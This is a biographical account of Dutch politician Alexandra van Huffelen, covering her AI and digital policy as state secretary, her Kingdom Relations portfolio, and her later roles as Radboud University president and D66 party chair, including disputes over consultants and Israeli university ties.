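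In April 2024 Van Huffelen told MPs that the Netherlands had pressed in the negotiations for companies offering AI systems to be required to assess and counter risks to human rights, including discrimination. It also wanted organisations using high-risk systems to make their own assessment, because the same software can affect different groups depending on where it is used. Governments would have to register when they used such systems as well as when they supplied them, and citizens would be able to complain. These demands echo the lessons of the benefits scandal.

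All these points made it into the law, though not necessarily because of the Netherlands. The European Parliament, for example, had also pushed for an assessment of fundamental rights. Dutch MPs had wanted to go further and adopted a motion to ban "disruptive" algorithms, but Van Huffelen told them that the law classified these as high-risk instead. When questioned, she referred to the EU's separate law on online platforms.

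When asked, Van Huffelen said there were now enough legal frameworks for government algorithms. Six Dijkstra, of the centrist party NSC, had reason to doubt this. The EU's highest court had recently ruled against automated credit scores, and the state's lawyer had concluded that opaque risk profiles without a specific law behind them were most likely illegal. In January, MPs had asked for a list of algorithms that might be affected. She had postponed her answer, and in the debate she wanted more time and advice from the AP. She could hardly know that the frameworks were sufficient while that question was open.

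Six Dijkstra also had a more basic objection to Van Huffelen's approach. He said that in earlier affairs people had usually noticed that an algorithm discriminated, but those in charge had ignored the warnings, and that more checklists would not fix this. He preferred a few clear principles and a strong regulator. She answered that the principles had existed long before and that the new rules made them concrete.

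### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, became a political subject halfway through her term. In April 2023 MPs adopted a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski calling for a government-wide view of it. The coalition collapsed over asylum policy in July 2023, so she was again in a caretaker cabinet when she delivered that view.

In December 2023 the cabinet took a provisional position that in principle barred civil servants from using tools such as ChatGPT without a government contract, since the suppliers could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law. At the same time, Van Huffelen was looking into what the technology could do for government. Her letter of 11 December (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023) concerned a quick study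 of the technology's impact on IT and government staff. Van Weerdenburg had asked whether it could ease staff shortages.

On 18 January 2024, Van Huffelen and the ministers for economic affairs and education, Adriaansens and Dijkgraaf, presented the broader vision on generative AI to parliament in *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (2024). The Netherlands was among the first EU countries to publish such a document. Rijksoverheid's *Overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* lists disinformation, discrimination and growing economic inequality as risks, and says the technology should serve human welfare and autonomy, sustainability, prosperity, justice and security. It also mentions benefits such as faster medical diagnoses and better care, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands formulates vision to address risks of GenAI*. The cabinet announced action on six points, according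 to Computable.

At the launch, Van Huffelen cited the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI may affect some 60% of jobs in advanced economies, according to Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert visie op generatieve AI*. Kathmann, an MP for GroenLinks-PvdA, liked the document but said in April that it was time to move "from vision to action". She said that municipalities were still using inscrutable algorithms to detect fraud, and that surveillance at work was increasing, mostly where employees were already in a weak position. MPs had sent written questions about the vision on 16 February, and the answers came on 27 June, days before Van Huffelen left office.

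### Her views on AI risk

Van Huffelen mainly worried about what companies and governments did to people with data and software. In the Leiden lecture she called the digital world a "Wild West" that politicians had left unregulated for too long because they looked only at the opportunities. She said that about 2.5 million people in the Netherlands lacked digital skills, that they were often the ones who needed the government most, and that they should be able to reach a person instead of a bot. She also said that people gave away their data without knowing who held it, and could lose a job or get into trouble with the authorities as a result.

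Van Huffelen gave an example of disinformation from her own office. An assistant had searched for news about a planned centre for asylum seekers in Tubbergen, and for days afterwards saw only posts suggesting that someone should set the centre on fire.

Van Huffelen called the digital world an "untamed beast", said it was almost impossible to control, and admitted to being somewhat pessimistic. Mare noted that she did not explain how or when she would give people more control over their data. She sounded more confident in parliament, where Leijten complained of "management speak" in which everything was always about to happen.

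By April 2024 she was also warning about the errors of language models. She told MPs that these systems "hallucinate", or give wrong information, and that the government had to prevent this before using them to help citizens. She still wanted to use them, and mentioned a French project in which staff at municipal counters answer residents' questions faster with generative AI. She also suggested that algorithms could tell people which benefits they were entitled to, or even pay those benefits automatically.

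In the Leiden lecture and her opening statements in the two debates, Van Huffelen did not raise the risk of people losing control of advanced AI systems or of such systems causing a catastrophe. When she spoke of losing control in February 2023, she meant people losing control over their own lives. In April 2024 Van der Werf, a D66 MP, asked whether disruptive algorithms counted as models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Van Huffelen answered by referring to the rules for social media. Her concerns reflected the harm she had seen a simple scoring model do. The MPs questioning her mostly shared these concerns but disagreed with her about the speed and legal force of measures.

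### Kingdom Relations

The other half of her post concerned the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom. The Daily Herald reported that she succeeded Raymond Knops. Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten are countries with their own governments, while Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba are special municipalities of the Netherlands. On the government's English profile page, she promised to work with the islands "on the basis of equality". The promise was delicate because the Dutch government had ruled the islands as colonies and still held most of the Kingdom's money and power. On 19 December 2022, Rutte apologised on behalf of the state for its role in slavery. The apology directly concerned her portfolio, because many people on the islands descend from people the Dutch enslaved.

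### Her successors

Zsolt Szabó of the PVV took over in July 2024 with the same combination of digital policy and Kingdom Relations that his party had criticised two years earlier. The government's view of generative AI changed little at first. In a written answer that the Tweede Kamer published soon afterwards, the government still promised to limit the technology's risks and to use it, for instance against disinformation. In another answer published by the Tweede Kamer in the following parliamentary year, the government called a new national digitalisation strategy the foundation of its digital policy and looked for ways to use AI to make public services and policy work more efficient.

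By 2026, in the cabinet of her fellow D66 member Rob Jetten, the digital portfolio no longer clearly belonged to one state secretary. Aerdts (2026), state secretary for economic affairs and climate, sent parliament the year's programme for digital affairs in *Planningsbrief Digitale Zaken*. Eric van der Burg, state secretary at the Interior Ministry, handled the government's own IT.

The priorities had also shifted towards independence from foreign suppliers. *Kabinet kiest voor maximale digitale soevereiniteit* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the cabinet chose to build a government cloud, where possible in the state's own data centres, with the first applications due by the end of the year. There was almost no money for the planned Dutch Digital Service, which was meant to reduce reliance on outside IT companies, according to *Zonder budget dreigt Nederlandse Digitale Dienst papieren tijger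 te worden* (Monterie, 2026). IT trade associations complained that the cabinet had so far carried out very little of its digital agenda, according to *Ict-branche* (Monterie, 2026).

In 2024 an MP asked Van Huffelen whether algorithms could free up officials' time. The idea was that officials would spend that time listening to residents. By contrast, in October 2026 Van der Burg was counting on IT and AI to help shrink the civil service, according to *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* (Monterie, 2026).

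The human rights assessment has fallen furthest behind her timetable. In February 2023 Bouchallikh said that no government body had carried one out. In April 2024 Van Huffelen told MPs that such assessments were compulsory, but she was relying on the AI Act, which had not yet taken effect. She expected its main rules to apply from around mid-2026. In August 2026 the AP was still urging organisations to prepare for the compulsory test before they use high-risk AI. The test will apply from December 2027, according to Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*.

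## After government: Radboud University and the D66 chair, 2024–2026

Van Huffelen left the government on 2 July 2024, when the next cabinet took office. While still state secretary, she had twice stood for election as a *lijstduwer* ("list pusher"), a candidate who takes a low place on the list to lend the party a familiar name rather than to win a seat. In the general election of November 2023 she was number 73 on the D66 list and received 1,119 votes, and the party won nine seats. In the European election of June 2024 she was number 33 and received 3,760 votes, and D66 won three seats.

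In September 2024 she announced that she would run for D66 party chair to succeed Victor Everhardt, who was stepping down. She had first run eleven years earlier. On 11 November, Radboud University in Nijmegen announced that she would become president of its Executive Board. Two days later she won the party election with 65% of the vote, defeating the only other candidate, Janarthanan Sundaram. She became party chair on 23 November and started at Radboud on 1 February 2025.

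### What the two posts involve

The programme for D66's September congress shows how the party chair's work differs from the party leader's (D66, 2025). Van Huffelen opened the day, the national board took questions, members dealt with the party's finances and election programme, and Rob Jetten gave the party leader's speech.

The Executive Board runs the university day to day and sets general policy for its faculties. According to Radboud University, Van Huffelen is responsible for strategy, alumni, impact and knowledge security (keeping sensitive research from people who could misuse it). The rector, José Sanders, handles education, research and student affairs, and the vice president handles finance and buildings. A separate Supervisory Board employs all three. Van Huffelen was the university's first female president, and for her first months all the members of the Executive Board were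 women.

### The dispute over the double role

The party post takes at least 16 hours a week on top of the full-time presidency, which makes a working week of 56 to 60 hours even if nothing unexpected happens. Max Visser, vice-chair of the university's Works Council, warned that political events often make party work take longer than planned. Marc van Oostendorp, a professor of Dutch, thought Van Huffelen's plan to continue in politics showed "little commitment beforehand" and wanted a president from the university's own community. Both spoke in Vox's *A prominent politician as university president* (2024), where others welcomed her contacts in The Hague at a time of budget cuts. Esther-Mirjam Sent, then a professor of economics at Radboud and chair of the Labour party (PvdA), looked forward to having her as a fellow party chair.

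Van Huffelen replied that the university would be her main job, that administrators commonly have other positions, and that most of the party work falls in evenings and weekends, according to Vox's *Alexandra van Huffelen appointed new President of the Radboud University Executive Board* (2024). When she started, she told Vox that she was used to long hours, and that Kingdom Relations and digital policy had been "two almost full-time jobs". However, an MP had complained in 2022 that combining those two portfolios divided her attention.

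Paul Bovend'Eert, an emeritus professor of constitutional law, had a more fundamental objection. His argument in *A President of the Executive Board with a heavy political office* (2024) began with the law on higher education, which requires universities to promote academic freedom. Researchers and lecturers have that freedom only if they can work without pressure from politics or business. He argued that board members should be as independent as academics, because university boards had once only administered but now developed strategies for study programmes and research projects. He thought the appearance of partisan influence was reason enough for Van Huffelen to give up the party chair, though he did not accuse her of planning to favour D66.

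She answered that there "just shouldn't be any political influence", that researchers decide what they want to study, and that the Supervisory Board keeps watch. Her answer addresses actual interference but does little about the appearance of it, which does not depend on how carefully she behaves. Strategy, the board task that worried Bovend'Eert, is also in her own portfolio. However, he was writing before she had started and had no decision of hers to cite.

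As a safeguard, Van Huffelen's contract with the university requires her to give up the party chair if the Supervisory Board finds that the two posts clash, in time or in substance. Vox's *Alexandra van Huffelen’s presidency of the Executive Board takes precedence* (2024) reports that Mario van Vliet, the board's chair, explained the clause to staff and student representatives in December 2024. The board can decide this on its own but needs "objectively good reasons", which the contract does not define. The decision therefore rests with the body that appointed her and had already agreed to the combination. D66 saw no problem either, and pointed out that all its recent chairs had held other jobs.

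When she started, D66 was in opposition and the university was fighting the government's cuts, so both her organisations wanted much the same thing. In February 2026 Jetten became the first D66 prime minister, and he addressed the party's congress in that role days later, according to *Optimism Wins* (2026) from the ALDE Party, the European liberal party. Since then, whenever Radboud wants something from the cabinet, its president has to press a government led by her own party. The potential conflict of interest is therefore sharper than the one Bovend'Eert described, but it does not seem to have revived the dispute. When staff turned against the board a few months later, they complained mainly about how it managed the university.

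Radboud's website still listed her as party chair in late October 2026, so she most likely still held the post in December.

### Budget cuts and falling student numbers

When Van Huffelen arrived, Radboud was under financial pressure because the government was cutting university budgets and student numbers were falling. She had joined the education protest in The Hague in November 2024 and promised to fight the cuts "tooth and nail". The Senate had yet to debate the cuts, which she warned would damage the Dutch knowledge economy as well as the universities. She proposed to respond to the loss of students by finding new income and working more efficiently while sparing teaching and research.

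By June 2026 she was calling the cuts "painful, but unavoidable". She did not say in either interview how large they were. The board was considering centralising support services to eliminate duplicated work between departments. Stephan van Galen, vice president since September, planned to examine how to organise those services and the university's buildings more efficiently. He said in Lambeets and Heimel's *Nieuwe vicevoorzitter wil graag student in het college van bestuur* (2026) that cutting costs also offers opportunities to work smarter. The board had moved from resisting the cuts to carrying them out, which was probably inevitable but lost it support among staff.

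### Ties with Israeli universities

When Vox interviewed Van Huffelen at the start of her presidency, a cleaner was washing the words "cut ties" off a wall beside the board's office. Pro-Palestinian activists wanted the university to break with all Israeli institutions. She declined to predict what the board would do and said she would wait for an advisory committee.

The committee reported in early April 2025. It concluded that Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University were contributing to serious and systematic human rights violations, according to Vox's *Committee advises Radboud University to suspend cooperation with Israeli universities* (2025). It advised freezing ties until the two universities met certain conditions. The board spoke to administrators of both but did not change its assessment, and on 21 May it suspended the partnerships with immediate effect. The deans supported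 the decision. In Radboud University's statement, Van Huffelen called it "a clear and strong message".

Radboud suspended its partnerships with Israeli universities and can resume them once the conditions are met, so Dutch News' *Radboud cuts ties with Israeli universities over human rights* (2025) makes the decision sound more final than it was. The suspension covered only agreements between whole institutions, so individual researchers and international consortia could continue their collaborations. The University Joint Assembly, which represents staff and students, supported the suspension but had hoped to end those collaborations too. The board replied that this would restrict academic freedom too much. According to Vox's *Radboud University is suspending its partnerships with Israeli universities*, Radboud would also have had to leave many projects in Horizon, the EU's research programme,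 as well as the particle physics laboratory CERN.

The protests continued, and activists broke windows at the building that houses the board. The board later went further and ruled out new collaborations with Israel, this time speaking of "genocidal violence", according to Vox's *Radboud University will not enter into new collaborations with Israel*. Van Huffelen had described herself as someone who does not put off difficult decisions. She took the first one within four months, although it closely followed the committee's advice and Tilburg University had taken a similar step earlier that month.

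### The dean's resignation and the dispute over consultants

The most serious criticism of Van Huffelen's presidency so far came from Paula Fikkert, dean of the Faculty of Arts, who told her staff on 26 May 2026 that she was resigning. She had won a large European research grant that left her too little time, but she also disagreed with the board's new strategy. Vox's *Dean of the Faculty of Arts resigns* (2026) quotes her as writing that consultants, rather than the university's own academics, now determined its direction. She wrote that they set performance targets for the efficient use of staff and money, whereas a university's strength lies in the creativity and curiosity of its people.

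Two days later, 267 members of the faculty had signed an open letter supporting her, according to Vox's *Paula’s concern is our concern* (2026). Staff and students elsewhere followed. Five former administrators of the university also wrote an open letter. GeenStijl's *Oud-bestuurders Radboud beginnen War on universiteitsbaas Alexandra van Huffelen*, a blog post that mocks both sides, quotes them as saying that the board's tendency to centralise might suit a ministry but not a university. They called the use of consultants a "ministerial virus".

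The board met arts staff in early June, and 116 people registered. Afterwards Van Huffelen answered questions in Vox's *Executive Board responds to unrest*. She said four outside consultants had gathered information and organised discussions for the strategy but had made no decisions. The board had needed them, she said, because it had no strategy team of its own and had to finish by the end of 2025. She added that some deans valued working with the consultants, but acknowledged that the board had "somehow lost connection" with the staff.

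Fikkert's account in that interview was milder than her email. She said that the strategy had moved too fast for anyone to keep up, and that deans could not pass on what they heard because the board treated everything as confidential. If so, the consultants mattered less than the deadline and the secrecy, both of which the university's leaders controlled. The latest staff survey also showed much less confidence in the board than in 2024, although Van Huffelen pointed out that many other scores had improved. Strategy was her portfolio, and on arriving she had told Vox that she had learned at Essent not to run a large organisation from the top down. The dispute suggests that she found this hard to do under time pressure.

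After the criticism, the university withdrew two job advertisements for strategy staff. In September the board began a tour of the faculties and several other departments, with nine sessions planned up to 9 December. Lambeets (2026) noted in *Rondgang van het college van bestuur start woensdag in rechtenfaculteit* that the university presented the tour on its website as a chance to talk about life on campus and was less open about the unrest behind it. Decates (2026) reported in *Harm Kaal volgt Paula Fikkert op als decaan aan de Letterenfaculteit* that Harm Kaal, a professor of applied history, was due to succeed Fikkert on 1 December.

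### The visit to Aruba, Bonaire and Curaçao

In the week of 19 October 2026 Van Huffelen travelled to the three islands with two students who work for the university. She wanted to recruit students, strengthen ties with the University of Curaçao, and discuss how graduates could return home after studying in the Netherlands. She already knew the islands' leaders from her years as state secretary for Kingdom Relations. During the trip she met Curaçao's prime minister, Gilmar Pisas. The university's marketing director, Bart van Kuijk, said that she had access to people whom ordinary recruiters could not reach.

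Critics dismissed the trip as a junket to a warm destination. The money came at least partly from the budget for recruiting bachelor's students, but a spokesperson could not say what the trip had cost and called it a lasting investment, as Heimel and Lambeets (2026) report in *Waarom is collegevoorzitter Alexandra van Huffelen op Aruba, Bonaire en Curaçao?*

Van Huffelen defended the visit in an interview with van der Hulst and Decates (2026), *Alexandra van Huffelen legt uit waarom ze de ABC-eilanden bezocht*. The islands belong to the Kingdom, she said, people born there have Dutch passports, and the university's strategy calls for more students. The group had visited ten schools, and up to eighty people had attended some sessions. She named Erasmus University and The Hague's university of applied sciences as competitors that also recruit there. She admitted it was hard to say how many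 students such visits bring in.

Judging by the programme, this appears to have been a working trip. But without the cost or any enrolment figures, nobody outside the university can judge whether it was worth the money.

The interviewers also raised the brain drain, since many young people who leave the islands to study never come back. Van Huffelen answered that a university should also care where its students end up. She suggested internships at the central bank of Curaçao and Sint Maarten, the government of Aruba or the hospital on Bonaire, and said that graduates needed help finding jobs and housing and repaying student debt. The government schemes that used to provide such help no longer exist. Her ideas address a real problem, but most were still plans, while recruitment had already begun.

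### Technology after July 2024

Van Huffelen's new positions give her little direct say over digital policy. At Radboud, the rector is responsible for education, so any university rules on generative AI in teaching are not evidence of Van Huffelen's own views. At D66, members vote on the election programme, and Jetten is the party's political leader.

AI, digital sovereignty and dependence on American technology companies did not come up in her interviews with Vox in February 2025 and June 2026. Both were about running the university, so they offer little evidence of whether she has lost interest in these subjects. In the interview about the Caribbean trip, she mentioned the chipmaker NXP, which needs people trained in semiconductors, but only as an example of how the university works with employers in Nijmegen.
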